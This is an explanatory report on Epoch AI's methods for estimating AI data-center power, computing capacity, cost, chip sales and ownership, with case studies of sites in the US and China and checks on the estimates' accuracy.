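Photographs don't show the chip type, and companies rarely disclose it for a particular building. Epoch AI therefore uses its estimates of chip ownership to see which chips the owner was acquiring shortly before the building opened, assuming that chips enter use one quarter after they are sold. For a Google data center that began operating in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7. For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200.

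The delay is needed because chips go through several steps after the chipmaker records the sale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the chipmaker records revenue on delivery to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. That company still has to build and ship the servers, and installation can then take weeks or months. One quarter is a reasonable average, but some buildings will take longer.

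A company's total purchases also don't show which chips it installed in a particular building. If Epoch AI assumed that a 100 MW Microsoft building contained DGX B200 servers when it actually contained leftover H100s, it would overstate the building's computing capacity by about 62%, even if it had measured the power perfectly. An error in the opening date can have a similar effect when the owner is switching to a new generation of chips.

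At Omaha, this assumption produces a tenfold difference between buildings with the same power. Epoch AI assigns 79 MW to all five, but its estimates of their computing capacity depend on when each one opens:

| Building at Google Omaha | Operating date | Added computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 H100e |
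| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 H100e |

Buildings 4 and 5 account for 78% of the site's projected computing capacity, but the land for both was still empty in May 2026. Their capacity figures are mostly a forecast of how efficient Google's chips will be in 2028.

### When a disclosed chip count takes priority

Sometimes a company says how many chips it has installed, and of what type. Epoch AI considers this more trustworthy than an estimate from cooling equipment and uses it instead. It can then run the chip model in reverse:

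IT power = Q × P × s × o

The result gives an independent check on the cooling model, but the analyst still has to understand what the company counted, which Nvidia's naming makes difficult. A "GB200" is a module with two B200 GPUs, and an NVL72 rack contains 36 of these modules. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources that refer to "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs. With the overheads above, 50,000 GPUs would need about 105 MW of IT power, while 50,000 modules would need 209 MW. Even a rough estimate from the cooling equipment could help show which reading is right.

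Analysts can also assign a correct chip count to the wrong buildings. Epoch AI had included five older data centers at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio because it believed Meta had refitted them with 129,000 H100s. An industry expert familiar with the project said that those weren't the buildings with the H100s, and that the first of Meta's tent-like structures wasn't for AI at all. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it removed all six buildings in April 2026, which cut the site's projected computing capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. Epoch AI could not have made this correction using either model.

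### Estimating the cost

Epoch AI's cost model multiplies IT power by a single price of $38 billion per gigawatt. Of this, $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for construction, land and connections to utilities. The example building with 100 MW of IT power would cost:

0.1 GW × $38 billion = $3.8 billion

The figure was higher when the database opened, mostly because it used *server* power, which leaves out switches and storage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Dividing by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, almost the same as today's price. A gigawatt of total facility power costs less, typically $30 billion, because part of that power goes to cooling.

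This model is cruder than the other two because its only input from the site is IT power. Any error in the power estimate carries over into the cost, and the model ignores the type of chip and the opening date. Epoch AI's justification is that the price of AI chips per watt has been almost flat over time. That may hold on average, but the price a company negotiates for its chips can differ a lot from the average, as can local wages and tax breaks. At Omaha, the model estimates that the first and fifth buildings cost $3.0 billion each, although the fifth has an estimated ten times the computing capacity. The model also ignores that Google helps design its own chips, which could make them much cheaper than Nvidia's.

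The $38 billion is the capital needed to open a site, and the owner may repay loans for years afterward. Epoch AI has a more detailed model of the annual cost of a typical 1 GW site owned by an American hyperscaler. It spreads the capital cost over the life of the equipment and adds electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes, for a total of $8.5 billion a year. The annual cost would be about $13 billion if the servers lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven. Electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion a year, at the model's average price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The model describes a hypothetical site, so an investor can't use it to find out what Google spent in Omaha.

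### What capacity does not show

All of these estimates describe what a site could do at its peak. Average power use is lower than capacity, which Epoch AI attributes to idle time and maintenance. Even electricity use doesn't show how much useful work the chips do, because they can draw power while waiting for data from memory or other chips.

The H100e figure also depends on the type of work, because it counts only 8-bit calculations. Companies often use 4-bit numbers to run finished models for customers. A GB200 chip is twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, according to Nvidia's data sheet, while an H100 has no faster 4-bit mode. At 4 bits, the GB200 building in the example would have about 3.5 times the peak speed of the H100 building, rather than 1.75 times. Nvidia advertises even larger gains for some tasks, partly because its newer racks move data between chips faster, but these are the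 company's own projections.

The models also can't show who uses a site or what for. The estimates of power and computing capacity for the Omaha site would be the same whether Google DeepMind used all of it or none of it, and whether the chips were training a new model, running experiments or answering customers' questions. Adding up the capacity of a site's buildings doesn't show how large a training run the site could support, because Epoch AI counts neighboring buildings as one data center whether or not a network connects them.

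## Estimating how many AI chips exist and who owns them

Estimates of the chip stock start from chipmakers' revenue, which listed companies report every quarter. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue among its products, then divides each amount by a price:

Chips sold = revenue × product's share of revenue ÷ average price

Nvidia regularly reports its data-center revenue, but not each product's share of it or chip prices. That revenue includes networking equipment, so Epoch AI uses the narrower category of "compute" revenue, which was $102.3 billion out of $115.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. The product shares come mostly from executives' remarks to investors. The prices come from press reports and analysts and are the weakest part of the calculation.

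### One quarter of Nvidia's sales

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia sold $11 billion of its new Blackwell chips. Epoch AI puts their share at about 33%, which implies roughly $33 billion for all products. The H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules, made up about 13% of sales in that period. That leaves 54% for the H100 and H200, which belong to the older Hopper generation. Using the middle of Epoch AI's price range for each product, and treating the whole $33 billion as chip sales:

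Blackwell: $11 billion ÷ $37,200 ≈ 296,000 chips

Hopper: $33 billion × 54% ÷ $28,200 ≈ 632,000 chips

H20: $33 billion × 13% ÷ $12,200 ≈ 352,000 chips

The total is about 1.28 million chips. The simple version gives 296,000 Blackwell chips for Nvidia's fiscal quarter. About 70% of that quarter fell before the end of December 2024, which implies about 207,000 chips. This is close to the 201,000 in Epoch AI's table, which uses the full model, for the last calendar quarter of 2024.

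Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each one matters:

| Assumption | Blackwell | Hopper | H20 | All chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 296,000 | 632,000 | 352,000 | 1.28 million | 1.43 million |
| Blackwell price of $33,000 | 333,000 | 632,000 | 352,000 | 1.32 million | 1.53 million |
| Blackwell price of $42,000 | 262,000 | 632,000 | 352,000 | 1.25 million | 1.35 million |
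| Blackwell share of 25%, Hopper 62% | 222,000 | 726,000 | 352,000 | 1.30 million | 1.34 million |
| H20 share of 20%, Hopper 47% | 296,000 | 550,000 | 541,000 | 1.39 million | 1.38 million |

In the last row, the number of chips rises by 8% while computing capacity falls by 4%. The H20 is cheap, so the same revenue represents more chips, but each counts as only 0.15 H100e. Headline figures for the number of chips sold therefore may not show whether the computing power sold rose or fell.

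The two Blackwell prices in the table, $33,000 and $42,000, are the ends of Epoch AI's range, whose width Epoch AI called "somewhat unprincipled." HSBC, a bank, estimated that a rack of 72 GB200 chips sells for $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip, while SemiAnalysis estimated up to $3.5 million, or $49,000 per chip. Some of that money pays for networking, which Nvidia records separately, and some goes to other companies that assemble the servers. Epoch AI's model repeatedly draws a random value from each range and reports the median result and the range containing the middle 90% of results.

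### Checking the result against Nvidia's statements

A rare disclosure by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes it possible to test the method. He said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell "GPUs" by October 2025, excluding China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the second figure means 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips, which is about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, which is about 15% too low.

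The Hopper comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. In January 2026 Epoch AI found an error in its code that had made prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. Correcting the error pushed the Hopper total above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total ended up almost where it had been. Because Epoch AI adjusted its prices to match Nvidia's figure, the match can't confirm those prices. Huang said the 4 million Hopper chips had brought in $100 billion, while Epoch AI's model attributes about $126 billion to them. Rounding may explain part of that gap, and sales of servers and of a cheaper chip that Epoch AI doesn't count separately may explain some of the rest.

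Statements about supply are a rougher check. Nvidia said that by April 2025 its largest customers were installing almost 1,000 of the 72-chip racks a week. At that rate, they would install up to 1.9 million chips over the following 26 weeks, which is consistent with either Blackwell total.

Estimating sales for AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in selling AI chips to all buyers, takes another step because AMD reports AI chip revenue together with revenue from its ordinary server processors. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts from AMD's statement that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For the second quarter of 2025, it gives only a range for AI chips' share of data-center revenue, between 25% and 40%, before accounting for any uncertainty about prices.

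### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs to anyone, so it has no chip revenue to divide. But it buys them from Broadcom, a chip designer that oversees their manufacture, and Broadcom reports its revenue from AI chips. That revenue was about $20 billion in 2025. Broadcom has said that roughly 65% comes from custom chips, and analysts attribute about 90% of those to Google:

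$20 billion × 65% × 90% ≈ $12 billion

TPUs also have no market price to divide by, so Epoch AI estimates one by adding up what a chip costs to make, including its silicon, memory and packaging, and then allowing for Broadcom's profit margin. If a TPUv7 costs $5,000 to make, Google would pay Broadcom $12,500 for it at a 60% margin but $10,000 at 50%.

The mix of chip generations matters even more. A billion dollars would buy about 370,000 TPUv5e chips at $2,700 each, with a combined capacity of 74,000 H100e. The same money would buy only 244,000 of the newer TPUv6e chips at $4,100 each, but their combined capacity would be 226,000 H100e, three times as much. In January 2026, experts told Epoch AI that Google switches generations faster than Epoch had assumed in its model. Correcting this assumption raised the estimated computing capacity of all TPUs by 36%, but the estimated number of chips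 by only 5%.

Chip estimates made without revenue data can be far off, as happened with Amazon's Trainium2. In early January 2026, You and colleagues estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million of these chips, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. They had estimated that the two Project Rainier sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, held 1.3 million, and judged that this was about half of the total. On February 5, Amazon disclosed that 1.4 million had "landed," which could mean delivered or running. The estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure, and even the low end of the range was well above it.

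Both steps contributed to the error. Epoch AI now puts the two sites at about 1 million chips at the end of 2025, nearly three-quarters of Amazon's total. A supply-side forecast by Morgan Stanley in February 2025 was much closer. It predicted 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for that year, based on the packaging capacity that the manufacturer TSMC had set aside, but You and colleagues thought this was too low.

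Huawei's chips are even harder to estimate, because no supplier's accounts can be used the way Broadcom's are for Google. Epoch AI chooses among other analysts' estimates, which vary widely. For the Ascend 910C, Huawei's more powerful chip in 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 units, Bernstein 350,000 and Bloomberg about 300,000. The US Commerce Department estimated just 200,000 for all Ascend chips, though it may have counted only those made entirely within China's supply chain. Epoch AI sided with SemiAnalysis because its work was more detailed, and estimated that Huawei's 2025 chips had a total capacity of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

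That interval is too narrow to reflect how much estimates differ. Bernstein estimates 350,000 of each of Huawei's two main chips, or about 394,000 H100e at Epoch AI's conversion rates, which is below the bottom of the range. Epoch AI warns in a note in its data that readers shouldn't take the Huawei intervals "too literally."

### From sales to a stock

Epoch AI estimates the chip stock by adding up the quarterly sales of every maker it covers. The data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, around the start of 2023 for Google, and in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The total omits earlier chips and those from smaller makers, although Epoch AI has since added the Chinese company Cambricon.

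Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been scrapped. This makes little difference so far because sales have grown so quickly. The chips from 2022 and 2023 in its table add up to about 1.6 million H100e, so removing all of them would shrink a stock of 20 million H100e by only 8%. The omission will matter more when chips from the much larger purchases of 2024 and 2025 begin to wear out.

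Chips enter the total when they are sold, before anyone installs them, so idle chips count in full. Chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold don't count.

The first widely reported total came out on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI put it at more than 15 million H100e and added that the chips alone would draw over 10 GW. By May, Epoch AI put sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. The increase doesn't measure growth between January and May, because Nvidia's figures in the January release ended in October 2025, and Epoch AI had since raised its TPU estimate and cut its Trainium estimate by the equivalent of about 0.7 million H100e.

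In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual products and quarters, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Some errors in these estimates cancel out in the total, but an error in the estimated price of Blackwell would affect every quarter in which Nvidia sold it. Errors in the Nvidia estimates matter most because its chips account for over 13 million of the 20 million H100e.

The total for the end of 2025 is already out of date. Epoch AI estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A July 2026 New York Times article, quoted in chipbriefing's *Weekly*, gave a forecast that the number would double about every nine months. At these rates, the stock would have reached 40 to 49 million H100e by the end of September 2026. The Times article also attributed a figure of "about 20 million A.I. chips" to Epoch AI, which may be a count of H100 equivalents rather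 than physical chips.

### Dividing the stock among owners

Chips that companies design for their own use are easy to allocate. Epoch AI counts all TPUs as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's. The main difficulty is allocating Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia doesn't publish what each customer bought. It does report how much of its data-center revenue comes from its largest customers, and for most of 2025 "large cloud service providers" made up about 50%. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Meta isn't a cloud provider, so its purchases are not part of that 50%. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia said that "hyperscalers" made up slightly over 50%, but unlike the earlier group, this one included Meta.

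Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split the group's purchases by company. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's AI chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Such estimates were scarcer for 2025, so Epoch AI also looked at capital spending. Keeping Meta's estimated share of Nvidia's data-center revenue at 11% would have meant that Nvidia's chips became a smaller part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI work. Epoch AI thought this unlikely, so it raised the estimate to about 13%.

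On this basis, the five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other," which inflated the total by about 1 million H100e. With that error, the five companies' share would have been about 68%.

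The "Other" category includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, ordinary businesses, research laboratories and government-backed projects. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this category. Official sales to Chinese buyers have their own category, and a separate estimate covers smuggled chips.

Comparing the intervals for different owners can also be misleading, because they share a source of error. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, Microsoft and Meta probably both own more than estimated. Epoch AI points out that their intervals could therefore overlap even if Microsoft almost certainly owned more than Meta.

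### From owners to users

Working out who uses the chips adds more assumptions. Google is a good example because Epoch AI publishes each step. It first estimates how many of Google's chips were running at the end of 2025. If installation takes between half a quarter and two quarters, the answer could be anywhere from 55% to 87%, with a median of 69%. It then needs the share that went to Google DeepMind. Google has said that about half of its AI computing serves Google Cloud, whose customers use some of it to run DeepMind's models. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

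(50% × 35%) + (50% × 57%) = 46%

3.42 million H100e × 46% ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The 35% and the 57% are largely educated guesses, and the interval gets wider with each step:

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median H100e | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owned | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million | 1.4 |
| Chips Google had running | 3.42 million | 2.62–4.55 million | 1.7 |
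| Chips Google DeepMind used | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |

The estimate for OpenAI is firmer because it starts from the company's own disclosure of 1.9 GW. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's cloud suppliers bought the same mix of Nvidia chips as everyone else, and gets 1.74 million H100e. It also divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by the rental price of a chip, which gave 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when the power figures gave 384,000 H100e and the spending figures 506,000.

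The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity is a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put it at 1.4 GW. OpenAI could have had reasons to understate that number. But reported spending suggests an even larger gap between the two companies, since Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on computing in 2025 but supposedly had about 74% of its power capacity. Anthropic may have paid less for each chip, or added most of its capacity late in the year. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's total at 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

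Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI laboratory used about 1 million H100e, with an interval of 0.6 to 1.6 million. Meta also uses its chips to recommend posts and choose advertisements, and it hasn't disclosed how it divides them. With SpaceXAI's 615,000 included, the median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that were running.

### Counting known clusters

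The other way to measure the stock is to list the systems that people have reported and add them up. Epoch AI's GPU clusters database, which grew out of the research behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, is one such list. It gives each system's location and size, which sales figures can't provide, but it misses systems that companies don't disclose. According to a news summary of Epoch AI's documentation, the database covers only 10–20% of global capacity. That makes it unsuitable for measuring the total, and risky for comparing countries if companies in one disclose less than companies in another. The 15% share for China in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* could be skewed by such differences in disclosure.

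The Compute Index from Air Street Press also lists only a small share of the chips shipped, and the share is much smaller for new chips than for old ones. As of July 2026, it listed about 120,000 Blackwell chips in operation, or 4% of the 3 million Nvidia had shipped by the previous October. For the older Hopper chips, the share was about 11%. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of its capacity, an early stage of OpenAI's Abilene site alone would hold roughly 100,000 Blackwell chips.

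Air Street Press's index leaves out a cloud company's chips when the company doesn't disclose them. National supercomputers are easy to count because public institutions publish their exact size, but the much larger private fleets are mostly estimated or missing. A single private system, xAI's first Colossus with 200,000 chips, makes up 43% of the running Hopper chips in the index.

The index is more useful for showing how much of a publicized project exists. For systems that combine Blackwell chips with Nvidia's own processors, it lists 100,000 chips in operation, 309,000 being installed and 1.66 million that companies have only announced. Adding up press releases would give about 2.1 million chips, roughly twenty times the number Air Street Press could find running.

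## Tracking AI data centers in China

Lists of known sites are least complete for China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites in one edition were Chinese. It attributes this to what open sources can verify, not to where companies are building. Epoch AI also includes Chinese systems in its older database of GPU clusters, but it removes their names and rounds their specifications, so readers can't match an entry to a building.

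Much of the difficulty in tracking Chinese data centers comes from a lack of online permits, which help analysts estimate the size of American sites. Without them, Epoch AI finds it harder to tell what a company will build next, especially if construction hasn't started. Researchers who study China instead use government notices, tenders, corporate filings and local news. These can be specific; a tender, for example, may name the chip a buyer wants, which a generator permit doesn't. But they mostly record plans and ceremonies, so analysts rely more on satellite images to judge how large a site is and whether it is running.

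Government policy narrows the search because a national program called Eastern Data, Western Compute has steered data centers toward inland regions with plentiful power since 2021. Companies have built dozens in Guizhou Province in the past few years, according to Taipei Times (2026). But a data center's location in one of these regions isn't evidence that it does AI work. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* reports that many western sites still focus on general-purpose computing and storage.

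### Huawei's Horinger site

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives a timeline of a data center in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. Land clearing began in three zones on October 8, 2023, after an official ceremony. The West and South zones later gained enough cooling equipment for AI, but the North Zone didn't, so Epoch AI's estimate excludes it.

By February 24, 2025, Building 1 in the West Zone was structurally complete, and Building 4 in the South Zone lacked only several cooling towers. Epoch AI then looked for signs that the buildings had started working:

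- **Moving fans.** On June 11, 2025, some of the fans on Building 1's cooling towers had colored smears. Satellite cameras often record each color at a slightly different instant, so a spinning blade leaves colored traces in the combined picture. A still fan leaves none.
- **Water vapor.** On March 5, 2026, vapor had condensed above some of Building 1's towers. Epoch AI saw none above Building 4, where a crane was still standing, and concluded that this building wasn't yet running at full capacity. The two buildings had the same weather, which makes the contrast more informative than vapor at one building alone.
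- **Parked cars.** On May 12, 2026, Building 4 had colored smears on its fans and cars parked in front. Epoch AI counted it as operational from that day.

Moving fans are good evidence that some of the cooling is on, but they don't show that the building is at full load. Operators also run fans during tests, and only some of the fans were smeared. Epoch AI still counts a building's whole estimated capacity from the date of the image. The building may have started running earlier, and Building 4 could have started any time between March 5 and May 12.

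| Building | Operating date | Added IT power | Added computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 11, 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| 4 | May 12, 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 H100e |
| 5 | August 18, 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | December 22, 2026 (estimate) | 46 MW | 23,000 H100e |
| 6 | February 17, 2028 (estimate) | 135 MW | 37,000 H100e |

Buildings 1, 4 and 5 add up to 170 MW and 81,000 H100e. Building 5 accounts for nearly half of each total, and the evidence that it is running is from a single date.

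Epoch AI gets these figures from its cooling model, company disclosures and information about which Huawei chips were available. It assumes a mix of Ascend 910B and 910C chips. It also multiplies each building's chip capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. That rate describes a whole development zone, so Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier. If every rack were full, the estimate would be a good deal higher:

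81,000 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 107,000 H100e

The December date for Building 2 is based on a local government announcement of a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI takes this to mean that the structure was finished, and adds three months for installing servers. Building 1's fans were moving about three and a half months after its structure was finished, but Building 4 took more than 14 months to reach that stage from an almost finished structure, so the December date could be optimistic.

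Building 6 involves more guesswork. Earlier buildings at the site took about two years from the start of the shell to operation, while a similar one at Huawei's Wuhu campus took an estimated 550 days, and Epoch AI averages the two. The building can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI infers from the timing that these will be the 950DT version, and applies the 76% again:

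100,000 × 76% = 76,000 chips

37,000 H100e ÷ 76,000 chips ≈ 0.49 H100e per chip

Based on the power figure, Building 6 would provide about 270 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 480 in the buildings already running. Newer chips usually provide more per megawatt, so either the new chip is less efficient at 8-bit work or one of the assumptions is wrong.

### What Horinger shows about China

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had just 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis:

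81,000 ÷ 1,112,000 ≈ 7%

Horinger had 18% of Colossus 2's IT power, so less efficient chips explain a good part of the gap. Epoch AI has since raised its figures for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e, which makes the Memphis site the largest in the database by both measures and lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%. Errors in the Horinger estimate are unlikely to close the gap. If Horinger had 1.4 times the estimated power and every rack were full, it would have about 149,000 H100e, a tenth of Colossus 2's total.

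The American estimate also has firmer support. SpaceX's S-1, a filing that companies make before selling shares to the public, describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power." Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that the site had 121 chillers in September 2025, enough to cool about 200 MW. Epoch AI cites no comparable filing for Horinger.

A data center's computing capacity depends heavily on which chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates that Alibaba's data center in Hebei Province has 169 MW of power, almost the same as Horinger, but only 32,000 H100e of computing capacity, because Epoch AI believes that it uses Nvidia's slower H20. The same power could run about 116,000 H100s. Half of the 32,000 also depends on a guess about when three newer buildings would be ready. In late December 2025, some chillers on two of them had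 snow in their fan openings, which warm air from a running machine would have melted. Epoch AI expected all three to be ready by January 3, 2026, and doubled its estimate from that date without a later high-resolution image to confirm this.

Neither site shows how much AI computing China has. Huawei's largest data center is in Guizhou, not Horinger, according to Taipei Times, although the Guizhou site may not have more AI chips. Horinger's 81,000 H100e equals about 15% of the capacity that Epoch AI attributes to Huawei's chips from 2025 alone, so most of those chips must be somewhere else. Horinger does show that Huawei can run a site of more than 100 MW on its own chips. The site went from cleared land to its first working building in about 20 months.

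### Z.AI's reported gigawatt

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Z.AI, a Chinese AI developer formerly called Zhipu, had built a data center of about 1 GW using only Chinese chips. That would be nearly six times the power of Horinger. According to The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre*, the report relied on one person familiar with the matter, and only part of the site was operating. Bloomberg's source didn't disclose the location, so outsiders can't look for its cooling towers.

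They can still ask whether enough chips exist. At Horinger's ratio of computing capacity to power, a full gigawatt of IT power would come to:

1,000 MW × (81,000 H100e ÷ 170 MW) ≈ 476,000 H100e

That is about 90% of Epoch AI's estimate for all of Huawei's 2025 chips. If the gigawatt refers to total facility power and the peak PUE is 1.4, the share is still 64%. Z.AI would have had to outbid nearly everyone else in China, including Huawei's own data centers.

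Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* gives similar reasons for skepticism. It puts Huawei's shipments last year at around 812,000 AI chips and says that SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer, is running its most advanced stable process at over 93% of capacity. The fast memory that AI chips need is even scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026.

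Z.AI could have bought chips made in 2026 or chips from other Chinese companies, so the arithmetic doesn't rule out the claim. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) calls the site "1GW-class," which could refer to its electrical supply rather than the chips installed. A site with a one-gigawatt electrical connection and only a fraction of its racks filled would be consistent with both the report and the supply of chips. There is no public evidence that the site has a gigawatt of working chips.

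### Official totals and their units

The Chinese government publishes national totals for computing power, but they can't go straight into a comparison. Sinolytics gives the official total for AI computing as 788 EFLOPS by June 2025, where one EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second. That total counts operations on 16-bit numbers, which an H100 handles at half its 8-bit speed:

(788 × 10¹⁸) ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 796,000 H100e

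Anyone who took the total for 8-bit operations would get half as many.

Another official number looks smaller but may not be, because it counts 32-bit operations. In *More Than Meets the AI*, Hanso (2025) cites a national target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025. An H100 has a peak of about 67 × 10¹² ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so the target would take about 4.5 million of them. With the shortened 32-bit format that Nvidia offers for AI work, about 600,000 would be enough. The target also covers all of the country's computing capacity, which in 2023 included 14 national supercomputing centers and 633 large data centers, as well as 60 centers meant for AI.

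The 16-bit total is at least compatible with Epoch AI's ownership data, which put China's share six months later at just over 5% of about 20 million H100e, or roughly 1 million. The two measures differ slightly because the official total covers computing in China, whoever owns it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts in H100e and warns against relying on raw operation counts.

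### Planned data centers in Xinjiang

In July 2025 Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and corporate filings to investigate data centers in China's western deserts. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg found 39 planned sites in Xinjiang and Qinghai, whose builders expected to use more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips in total. The United States had restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022, and the project documents contained no explanation of how the builders would get them.

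Under one plan, the energy company Nyocor would install 250 H100 servers in a first phase and lease them to Infinigence AI, a computing company. At eight chips per server, that is 2,000 chips, or less than 2% of the total. About 70% of the planned capacity was in one government-backed complex near Yiwu, a desert town in Xinjiang.

Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that Bloomberg also confirmed a construction site outside Yiwu. The headline goes well beyond the evidence, because Bloomberg didn't find the chips. It established that companies had planned these projects, that officials had approved them, and that building was under way in at least one place.

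TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* reports that people familiar with US government investigations told Bloomberg they hadn't known about the construction in Xinjiang. They believed there were banned chips in China, but knew of no smuggling network able to bring 100,000 of them to one area. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports Nvidia's argument that smuggled products don't make for efficient data centers, although the company has an interest in playing down smuggling.

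Researchers could use later images to check part of the plan. If chips are distributed in the same way as capacity, the Yiwu complex would have about 80,000 of them and need roughly 117 MW of IT power, which should require a lot of visible cooling equipment. If images showed no such equipment, that would be evidence that the plan had not been carried out, but seeing it would not be enough to tell whether the racks held Nvidia's chips, Huawei's or none.

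### Licenses for legal imports

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing data for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X, a rare release of government records that can be used to check how many advanced American chips China could have imported legally. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million of these chips to Chinese buyers, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868, or about 26%.

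An H200 has the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100, and an MI325X is somewhat faster, so the approved chips would have provided at least 880,000 H100e in total. That is nearly as much computing power as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The companies had requested more than 3 million H200s, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that 3 million would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

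But approved chips have not necessarily been shipped. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists approvals of 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and almost 100,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for the ride-hailing company DiDi. The records mark all of these orders as "not shipped." In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

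An analyst who added the approved chips to an estimate of China's stock could therefore nearly double it by mistake. The records are more useful as an upper limit on legal imports of these two chips during those six months. They also help analysts guess which chips are in a building. For example, a Chinese data center that opened in mid-2026 is unlikely to be full of legally imported H200s. But the records don't cover smuggled chips or show which data center the approved chips would go to.

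## Checking the accuracy of data-center and chip estimates

A database of AI data centers can omit a site or list the wrong size, opening date, owner, or user. Epoch AI publishes error ranges for its coverage and power estimates. Its dates and the owners and users it lists are harder to check, but outsiders can compare old entries with newer ones and with what companies later disclosed.

### Missed sites

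Epoch AI's coverage estimate of December 3, 2026, was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so the sites it doesn't list could hold anywhere from a fifth to 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. There is no complete public list to compare the database with, so Epoch AI divides the capacity of the sites it knows by an estimate of all capacity. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of the same database, gives both numbers for March 31, 2026:

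5.2 million H100e ÷ 20.2 million H100e ≈ 26%

The 20.2 million total is Epoch AI's estimate of chip sales, so any error in it affects the coverage figure. Coverage would be 21% if the true total were 20% higher and 32% if it were 20% lower. An error in the estimate for one chip, such as the overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2, has a much smaller effect on the total. The 5.2 million is also an estimate, and overstating the size of known sites would inflate coverage.

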